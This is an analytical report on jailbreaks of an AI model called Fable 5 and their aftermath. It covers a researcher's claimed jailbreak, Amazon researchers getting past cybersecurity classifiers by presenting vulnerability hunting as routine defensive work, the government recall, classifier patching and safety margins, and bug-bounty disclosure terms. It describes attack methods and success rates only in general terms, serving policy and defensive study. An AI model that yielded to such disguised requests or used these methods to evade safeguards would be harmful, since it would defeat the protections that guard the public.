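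Still, Anthropic's wording implies that Fable 5 wrote the other outputs. SecurityWeek doesn't say which ones these were or how the company could tell. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so it could probably have looked up the conversations, but nobody outside the company could have.

Professional testers also had trouble telling whether Fable 5 or a lesser model was answering them, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. The Claude app shows a notice when Opus 4.8 takes over, but the notice may be missing from a cropped screenshot or lost when software combines answers from several models.

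### Whether they were dangerous

Nobody seems to have contradicted Anthropic's view that the information was harmless, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Testing it would take specialists who could compare the answers with what a search engine finds. Public screenshots are also a poor sample. Anyone who had obtained instructions for a chemical weapon would have a good reason not to post them, so a responsible jailbreaker's screenshots would probably look harmless even if the jailbreak was serious.

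Fable 5 can also give a harmful answer without any jailbreak. Anthropic sent it undisguised requests that were harmful or clearly broke its rules, and about 3% of the answers helped with the harm through the API, compared with about 1.5% on claude.ai. Someone who tries a hundred forbidden requests can therefore expect one or more to succeed without a jailbreak. Anyone who claims that a jailbreak caused an answer has to show that the plain request fails.

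Anthropic's review of usage has its own weakness, because a disguise that gets past the live classifiers might also get past whatever tools the company uses to search old conversations. Anthropic was looking for "genuinely dangerous" content, so it could have missed bypasses that produced nothing harmful.

The system prompt Pliny posted is the weakest evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and says it does not try to stop Claude from revealing them. SecurityWeek describes the posted text only as "allegedly" genuine. Even a perfect match with a published version would not prove that he had extracted it, since he could have copied it. The prompt might help an attacker understand when Claude is supposed to refuse, but it does not disable the classifiers.

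### Those who considered the restriction broken

Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that the restriction meant to keep Fable 5 from creating cyberattacks had lasted only days. Schneier is a widely read security expert, but his post is a few lines long and describes no test. Its text doesn't say who broke the restriction, though commenters assumed it was Pliny. One doubted that the jailbreak mattered much because hardly anyone else has Pliny's skill. That is reasonable if only an expert can use the method, but not if Pliny can turn it into a template for others.

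Infobae's headline also states as fact that Fable 5 was hacked, while the article attributes the claim to Pliny. His published evidence is too weak to support either conclusion. Schneier would have had a better case if he had cited the UK institute, whose testers got past the cybersecurity safeguards within hours, at least for single questions. The safeguards held up better for complete attacks.

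0DIN, a bug bounty company, ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 on launch day, but didn't check Pliny's examples. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. This is a large improvement, but Hall doesn't say how many jailbreaks are in the catalogue, what they asked for or what counted as success. The 11 may all have worked on subjects that no classifier covered, which would explain how they succeeded when 30 public jailbreaks failed on cybersecurity in Anthropic's launch tests. Hall also wrongly links Pliny's post to the export controls of 12 June, which followed a different report.

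*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides better evidence about the distinction Anthropic drew. In this study, fixed templates did worst and adaptive attacks did best. It used an automated attacker and counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The strongest attack on Fable 5 succeeded in 0.6% of attempts on cybersecurity, 8.2% on subjects such as hate speech and harassment, and 10.2% on child safety. On misinformation, the success rate across two kinds of attack was 21.7%.

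These results support Anthropic's claim that its protection is much stronger where it has classifiers. They also show that an automated attacker, without a human expert, could get harmful answers from Fable 5 on many other subjects. Only six of the 620 harmful answers that the judges confirmed across all attacks on Fable 5 concerned cybersecurity. Pliny's claim about psychological manipulation is therefore quite believable. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in the same two-version form in September, and 45.6% of attempts on that subject succeeded against it. But Franco used a different attacking model in that round, so the figure can't be compared directly with those for Fable 5.

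### What an outsider would need

No one appears to have independently checked Pliny's examples. He probably did get past some of Fable 5's own refusals, since Anthropic itself described his method that way. The public evidence does not show that he got dangerous help past a classifier.

To verify the jailbreak, an outsider would need complete conversations instead of screenshots, with a record of which model wrote each answer. They would also have to repeat the method on Fable 5 several times, using questions that Pliny had not chosen, and ask the same questions without the jailbreak for comparison. Specialists could then judge whether the answers went beyond what Opus 4.8 or an internet search provides. Pliny could have made this testing possible without publishing the jailbreak by giving it privately to a body such as the UK AI Security Institute.

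Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June, about two days after Pliny's post, which left little time to test the jailbreak. Anthropic brought the model back in July with a new classifier, so the public can no longer test the launch version. Anthropic has probably deleted its records of that week, unless it set them aside before the 30-day retention period ended.

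## The Amazon report, the recall of Fable 5 and the new classifier

Researchers at Amazon, not Pliny, found the jailbreak that led to Fable 5 being taken off the market. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and supplies much of its cloud computing. In the week of the launch, Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and found a way to make the model look for software flaws, which the classifiers should have prevented. The export controls of 12 June followed, and Fable 5 returned only with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique but also interrupts ordinary programming more often.

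### From the report to the recall

Amazon promptly told Anthropic what its researchers had found, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune reconstruction based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

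| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells White House officials and Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
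| 16 June | Talks in Washington have reached an impasse |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model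 already in wide public use.

### What Fable 5 did for the researchers

Anthropic privately showed the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to examine the code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the work as a routine defensive task. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into test programs.

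On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the recall, had mentioned only the discovery of a few simple, previously known flaws. Officials who had seen the report may therefore have known of something more worrying than Anthropic had told the public.

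Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All the models it tested could write the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line. So an attacker would have gained nothing from these answers that other models did not already offer. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which does not say how many attempts each model needed or how much direction it got.

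The public evidence doesn't rule out that the technique could have got Fable 5 to find difficult flaws in widely used software, which would have been much more serious. Many models are good at finding known or deliberately planted flaws, whereas Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 because it finds flaws that others miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of these special abilities, but it gives no results from attempts to push the technique further.

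### The administration's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails between Fable 5 and the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Sacks wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then "reluctantly" issued the controls. He thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon must be serious, and said Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He described his account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least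 some of it is second-hand.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the recall by fixing the flaw or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. An official also said that other companies' models did not pose the same kind of threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. This partly answers Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. The same gap in safeguards could matter more in Fable 5 than in Opus 4.8, whose abilities are less dangerous.

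According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarise, officials also insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those, and the UK AI Security Institute has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested. Sacks asked only for a fix to the reported jailbreak, which was much more reasonable. The government eventually lifted the controls after Anthropic made such a fix, so officials either never held firmly to the stricter demand or dropped it.

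The administration may have had other reasons. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. Relations were already poor because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of Claude. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls after Anthropic widened access to Mythos and before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. Still, it is unclear whether the same jailbreak in another company's model would have led to a recall.

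The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the 90-minute deadline came in the 1 p.m. call, which included no details of the threat. Going by Anthropic's 2025 figures, even its fastest retraining would have used up the 90 minutes before deployment, so by the time of that call it could comply only by withdrawing the model. But Anthropic had heard from Amazon earlier, and it hasn't said whether it had begun work on a patch. Officials could fairly complain if it spent that time arguing that the jailbreak was unimportant.

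### The case against a recall

Anthropic mainly argued that it had never promised perfect safeguards. At launch it said that people would probably find narrow jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make universal ones very hard to develop and to detect successful attacks quickly through monitoring. In its statement on the recall, the company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It thought that withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people on that basis would, if applied as a general standard, "essentially halt all new model deployments".

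This is a strong argument against recalling a model over every jailbreak, but it doesn't show that this jailbreak was minor. That depends on the comparison with weaker models and on how far the technique could go. Anthropic also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail. She argued that they had asked for the kind of help that software defenders need every day. In her view, removing that ability would make the model worse at defence, and other models would soon match it anyway. She had seen governments make a similar mistake in 2013, when an international export-control agreement restricted "intrusion software" so broadly that it also covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She later spent years on the US expert group that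 negotiated exemptions.

She was right that the work was defensive, but attackers also need to find flaws before they can exploit them. Kahn (2026) points out in Fortune that the same process could help an attacker. Fable 5's safeguards had also refused the direct request, so the researchers did get past a restriction Anthropic had chosen to impose. It seems fairest to call the result a jailbreak that produced mostly harmless help.

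On 14 June a group of security experts asked Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in an open letter to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised the letter, according to SC Media. It had over 40 signatories that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later. Signatories included people from Nvidia, Google and Sophos. They argued that the jailbreak had only allowed secure code review, that several other models could do the same, and that the recall took a good tool away from defenders while attackers kept theirs. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against defensive research with American models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

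The letter shows that many security professionals objected to the recall, but it is weaker evidence about the jailbreak because, according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read the paper. The signatories also described Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 does both better than any other model, or with its large lead over Opus 4.8 in the Firefox test. The signatories had a good case about the answers in the report, but they probably understated the capabilities that the safeguards were protecting.

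The order may also have been unlawful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". It relied on powers that Congress had not designed for AI systems the public uses over the internet, and it might conflict with court decisions that treat published computer code as protected speech. No court appears to have ruled on this before the government lifted the controls.

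The recall also had consequences outside Anthropic. British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 at the time. French politicians called for AI systems that no foreign government could switch off. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. If so, a recall over a fairly harmless jailbreak could make it harder for officials to learn about dangerous ones.

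### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic kept the same model and added a new safety classifier. It worked closely with the government to train the classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, Fable 5 may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

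At the maximum success rate of 1%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice, the same wording may fail every time, and a user who triggered the classifier 99 times would stand out to Anthropic's account monitoring. Anthropic has not said how well the classifier handles altered versions of the technique. In the patching experiments by Peng and colleagues, altered attacks got past a retrained classifier much more often than familiar ones, so the figure for the original technique is probably a best case.

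In Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, James stresses that Fable 5 can still find the flaws and that the classifier only intercepts the request. The fallback further reduces the practical benefit. Intercepted requests go to Opus 4.8, which could do the same work in Anthropic's tests, so users may get much the same help unless that model's own safeguards intervene. The patch mainly prevents people from using this technique to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has. That would be worth doing if the technique could reach them, but Anthropic maintains that it did not.

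Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It didn't say how much more often, so nobody outside the company can weigh the extra false positives against the added protection. The only public baseline is from launch day, when Anthropic reported that all of Fable 5's safeguards together triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Even before the patch, programmers presumably triggered the cybersecurity classifiers more often than that average suggests.

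Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the specific technique, but by treating more defensive work as suspicious, so her prediction was at least half right. This technique is unusually hard to patch without affecting legitimate users because it closely resembles an honest request for programming help. A classifier can more easily recognise a template with an elaborate disguise, since ordinary users rarely write anything like it.

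It isn't clear how long the patch took, because Anthropic hasn't said when the classifier was ready. The controls were lifted 18 days after the directive, so the work took at most 18 days from that point. It may have taken only a few days, since the same period included an impasse, government testing and negotiations over future cooperation. Anthropic and Moussouris described the technique publicly while Fable 5 was going offline or already unavailable. People who read about it then had to wait for the model to return, and by then Anthropic had patched it.

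### How the safety margin works

Anthropic blocks many cybersecurity requests that it believes to be harmless, and this safety margin affects how it judges the Amazon jailbreak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, harmful requests score at least 80, and the developer blocks everything above 50. The safety margin is then the range between 50 and 80. If someone finds a disguise that lowers every score by 20 points, a borderline request drops from 60 to 40 and gets through, but the classifier still blocks a harmful request that drops from 90 to 70.

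The disguise would have to lower that harmful request's score by more than 40 points to get it through. If the developer lowered the threshold to 30, the disguise would have to lower the score by more than 60 points, but the classifier would also block every harmless request that scores between 30 and 50. Anthropic accepted this kind of tradeoff when it gave Fable 5 an unusually large margin. In the month before the release, it had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

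In these terms, a minor jailbreak lowers the classifier's scores only enough to get borderline requests through, while narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks also get dangerous requests through. A real jailbreak doesn't lower every score by the same amount, so it can work well on one subject and fail on another.

A few days after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block, together with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks.

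| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate professionals |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
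| Benign use | Debugging, analysing logs, security training | Allow, with some false positives |

Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained belongs in the low-risk category because other models could find the same flaws, which supports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor. The exploit demonstration fits that view less well, because the list puts exploit development in the high-risk category and makes no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. Anthropic's definition of a minor jailbreak allows occasional access to ambiguous material, so the label is defensible, but the company was judging its own product against definitions it published after the event.

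The list is also hard to apply in practice, because whether Fable 5 should help to find a flaw depends partly on whether other models could find it, and this changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. A classifier has to decide during the conversation, perhaps before anyone knows what the flaw is. The easy way to deal with this uncertainty is to set a wide margin, but this blocks more of users' requests.

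### The terms of Fable 5's return

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers examined both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but its account gives no test results. If this account is accurate, government testers thought highly even of the safeguards that the Amazon researchers had bypassed. That makes it harder to argue that those safeguards were weak enough to require Anthropic to withdraw the model at once. It does not settle the dispute, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a serious gap.

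Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It presented these commitments partly as an extension of existing cooperation. They added to what the episode required of Anthropic, but they can't all be attributed to one patch, since the company had been working with the government on testing for nearly two years.

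Unconfirmed posts on social media claimed that someone had jailbroken Fable 5 again and that Anthropic had withdrawn it a second time on 1 or 2 July. The withdrawal is doubtful, because Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* on 4 July that the model was available to all users worldwide, and Anthropic said the same in the post with its list. Both accounts could have missed a brief interruption. Another minor jailbreak would be much less surprising, because Anthropic had just said that it expected many.

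### Loosening the safeguards

Over the next two months, Anthropic reduced the number of harmless requests that Fable 5 blocked. It began with the very broad biology classifiers, which were unrelated to the Amazon report. For the August update, Anthropic consulted internal and external experts and checked that the retrained classifier still generally flagged dangerous material. The 85% fall in biology fallbacks mostly helped people with everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and healthcare workers with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5. The company admitted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

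A change to the cybersecurity safeguards followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users of Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the same figure as a reduction in false positives. The two measures can differ because interventions also include correct blocks.

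Anthropic had been losing customers' goodwill because of the safeguards. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic had said in June that it was being conservative at first and would improve the safeguards over time.

The September change is less simple than the 60% figure suggests. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that it chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking, but that the safeguards still produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. The card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. By that definition, a harmless request that Anthropic deliberately blocks as part of the margin might not count, although Anthropic counted such requests as false positives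 in July. The comparison with Fable 5 at launch also leaves out the false positives that the June classifier added.

Part of the reduction came from letting Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. In June, the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to get that kind of help, but much of what they obtained would probably not require one under the new policy. The change does not extend to writing exploits, and according to the system card, Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. When Anthropic published the card, it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1. It has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

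## The technique withheld in July 2026, and how jailbreaks are reported and rated

On 24 July 2026, six weeks after the recall of Fable 5, Pliny the Liberator announced a universal technique that he said worked on every leading model, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. He said he would not publish it yet, which was unusual for someone known for posting jailbreaks soon after a model's release.

Pliny defends jailbreaking as responsible red-teaming, and holding a technique back fits that defence better than his usual practice does. But a withheld technique helps developers only if he shows it to them, and it is not publicly known whether he did.

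By December 2026, neither outside confirmation nor the technique had turned up. It is easy to believe that the technique drew harmful answers from Fable 5 on subjects that no classifier covers, because automated attacks had already done so. A technique that also reliably got past the biology and cybersecurity classifiers would be far more serious. Without complete conversations, nobody else can tell which kind he had.

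If he told no developer, withholding the technique may have kept it working for longer. A secret technique works until someone recognises it in the traffic, someone else reports it, or a new model happens to resist it.

A finder can also report a jailbreak privately or sell it, and the terms that developers offer influence which of these looks most attractive.

### Anthropic's two reporting programmes

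Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that concerns biological weapons, more than twice the top reward of 2024. The program runs all year, but participants have to apply. Accepted applicants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model and classifiers, along with a list of harmful biological questions that a jailbreak should get the model to answer. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to rate how detailed and accurate the answers are, and pays accordingly.

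Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may say that the bounty exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed, or to discuss the questions, the classifiers or the other participants. Anthropic may use and publish whatever they submit indefinitely.

The terms for cybersecurity jailbreaks are very different. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reporting them in that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, report it to other developers whose models it affects, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. This is coordinated disclosure, in which a finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it only after the developer has had an agreed period to fix it. Anthropic pays nothing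 for these reports, but it said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

Neither programme suits a technique like the one Pliny described. The bounty would pay him for the part that concerns biology, but he would lose the right to talk about it. He could publish under the HackerOne programme, but it covers only hacking and only Fable 5, not Opus 5.

Anthropic is more open about ordinary security flaws, such as a fault in one of its websites. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw that affects several AI services to report it to each company separately. It does not clearly permit bounty participants to do the same with jailbreaks, although a jailbreak is at least as likely as an ordinary flaw to work on a competitor's product.

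Stricter secrecy for biology is easy to justify, since a pandemic could kill far more people than most cyberattacks. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the cybersecurity channel because the recall had put it under pressure to show that it handled reports well, and that no similar pressure exists for biology. The timing fits this explanation, since the bounty already had its NDA in March and the open channel followed the recall. Anthropic may also consider biological jailbreaks too dangerous for an open programme, however.

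### The complaint about private reporting

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave have both tried to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, the non-profit that produced the July comparison of four frontier models. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, gets an uneven response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own schedule for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act.

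They object most to NDAs that never expire. Software security researchers traditionally kept quiet about a flaw for a few months while the company fixed it, and could meanwhile warn others it affected. Anthropic's bounty sets no date after which participants may speak, and OpenAI's has similar terms. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what was wrong with it, especially when they might not get paid.

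In their view, such terms protect developers' reputations more than the public. Anthropic's announcement about its first private bounty gives this view some support because it left out the partial jailbreaks. However, the accompanying paper included them, so the NDA did not keep them from the public permanently.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that someone who isn't in a bounty program has no safe place to report a weapons jailbreak directly to a developer. This slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic, which has a help page for reporting jailbreaks and was already inviting emails about safety problems when it announced its 2024 bounty. But a public address doesn't guarantee that the right team will read the message. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for a finding.

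Other developers offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which let users mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it. SpaceXAI gives an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, attaching redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

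This matters for any technique that works on every leading model. If the finder publishes it after Anthropic patches Claude, users of any other model whose developer never read the report are exposed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence. A company that records a danger creates evidence that could later help someone prove negligence, as legal scholars warned in 2024. This gives developers a reason to ignore reports, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that any developer has done so for that reason. To an outsider, a developer with too few staff to answer reports would look the same.

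Reporting can also be risky for the finder, because testing a model for harmful answers breaks the developer's usage policy. Companies often promise not to take legal action against people who report security flaws in good faith. But many of them exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so a jailbreaker can't be sure the promise applies.

### The case for secrecy

Nobody in this dispute wants finders to post weapons jailbreaks that still work, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs help to prevent this. They disagree with Anthropic about how much to keep secret once a jailbreak no longer works.

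The case for lasting secrecy is stronger for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. An attack on an ordinary flaw stops working once the company fixes the flaw and its customers install the update. A jailbreak prompt is still useful after a classifier patch, because a reworded version may get through and the original may work on a competitor's model.

But this is a much stronger reason to keep the prompt secret than to hide that it existed or how long the repair took. After its public challenge of February 2025, Anthropic described the general kinds of technique that had worked but withheld the prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose giving participants similar freedom. An NDA would still cover complete prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

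Even a general description can help a skilled attacker, so someone has to decide how much detail is safe to publish. Anthropic currently decides this alone, and the details concern failures of its own product.

Too much secrecy can also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's own warning that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on a black market if no legitimate channel pays well. Others may publish out of frustration or to force a quick fix. As an early sign, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, objecting to the NDA in a biology bounty for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One commenter was very interested in the subject but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. A few comments can't show how many capable people stay away, or what they do with their jailbreaks instead.

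### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main proposal is an independent organisation that would take jailbreak reports for every developer's models. It would check who the submitters are and grade each report by a common standard. Outside specialists would judge the models' answers. The organisation would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and everyone would keep the jailbreak secret for a limited period while the developers worked on a fix. Afterwards, it would help the finder publish with credit and pay them a bounty funded by the developers.

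They model this on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States. Since 1988 it has taken reports of software flaws, coordinated fixes among the affected companies and published advisories once the fixes were available. A company cannot indefinitely suppress a flaw that has been reported to CERT/CC.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released FLARE-AI, a free, open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems directly into CERT/CC's process. It gives people who find a jailbreak one place to report it, but it can't make developers respond, and it doesn't provide the other parts of the proposal, such as a bounty or a common grade.

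The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about flaws, but outsiders can't see how much they use it. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 created a US government clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part in it.

A clearing house would have problems of its own. Holding working jailbreaks for many companies' models would make it a target for thieves. A shared publication date would have to wait for the slowest developer or leave that developer's users exposed. If developers fund the clearing house, it will need protection from their influence. Gleave has an interest in the matter too, because his organisation does the kind of testing a clearing house would need, but that doesn't weaken his account of how developers treat reports.

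Under the proposal, the organisation would also report how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long each took to fix. Nobody now publishes these figures. Regular data on repair times would be better evidence of how long jailbreaks last than anecdotes are.

While such an organisation is being built, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make several changes that they could make on their own. Developers would narrow their NDAs, publish their rubrics, accept reports on both weapons and hacking all year, and share data on jailbreaks. They would also let finders appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the decision would appear in published statistics.

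### Reporting, publishing or selling

Someone who finds a jailbreak can already sell it legally. 0DIN, the bug bounty company whose catalogue was tried on Fable 5, began in 2024 as a Mozilla project to reward people who find flaws in AI models. It passes reports to the developers and also sells early access to the reports. 0DIN listed 61 public reports and 601 hidden ones on its *Public Disclosures* page, where it promised paying customers access hundreds of days before publication.

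0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak* (2025) records a jailbreak that its finder reported on 13 March 2025 and 0DIN published with his name on 23 July. He therefore got public credit after about four months, whereas Anthropic's bounty doesn't promise any. However, 0DIN's customers may have been able to read such a report before every affected developer had produced a patch. Many of these customers presumably want to protect their own systems, but each additional reader could leak the report.

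| Option | What the finder gets | What the finder can publish | Who learns of the jailbreak first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Up to $35,000 | Nothing about the jailbreak without consent | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 cybersecurity programme | No payment | The jailbreak, at an agreed time | Anthropic, and other developers if the finder tells them |
| 0DIN | A reward and public credit | A report that 0DIN releases later | Developers and paying customers |
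| Posting on X | Attention | Everything at once | Everyone |
| Black market | Whatever a buyer will pay | Nothing, if the buyer wants it to keep working | Probably criminals |
| Proposed clearing house | A reward and public credit | A general account after a fixed period | All affected developers together |

Someone with a biological jailbreak who mainly wants money does best with Anthropic's bounty, unless a criminal offers more. Anthropic's programme pays nothing for hacking jailbreaks, so the same person with one of those has a financial reason to go to 0DIN or a black market. This gap is odd, since Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 mainly because of its hacking abilities.

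A finder who wants recognition can get it through the cybersecurity programme after a delay or on X immediately, but may never get it through the biology bounty. Money in return for silence would do little for Pliny, who wants to defy restrictions and show the public what models can do. A channel that guaranteed a publication date might suit him better, even with a smaller reward.

These arrangements can only make reporting more attractive to people who find a jailbreak and are undecided about reporting it. They will not stop someone who wants to cause harm, and nobody has measured how many finders are undecided.

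### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers and governments also need to agree on which reports are urgent, as the recall had shown. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that developers had no common standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. Anthropic was already drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, and a few days later it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale.

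The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. A jailbreak's total points on four axes determine its level.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large time saving for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
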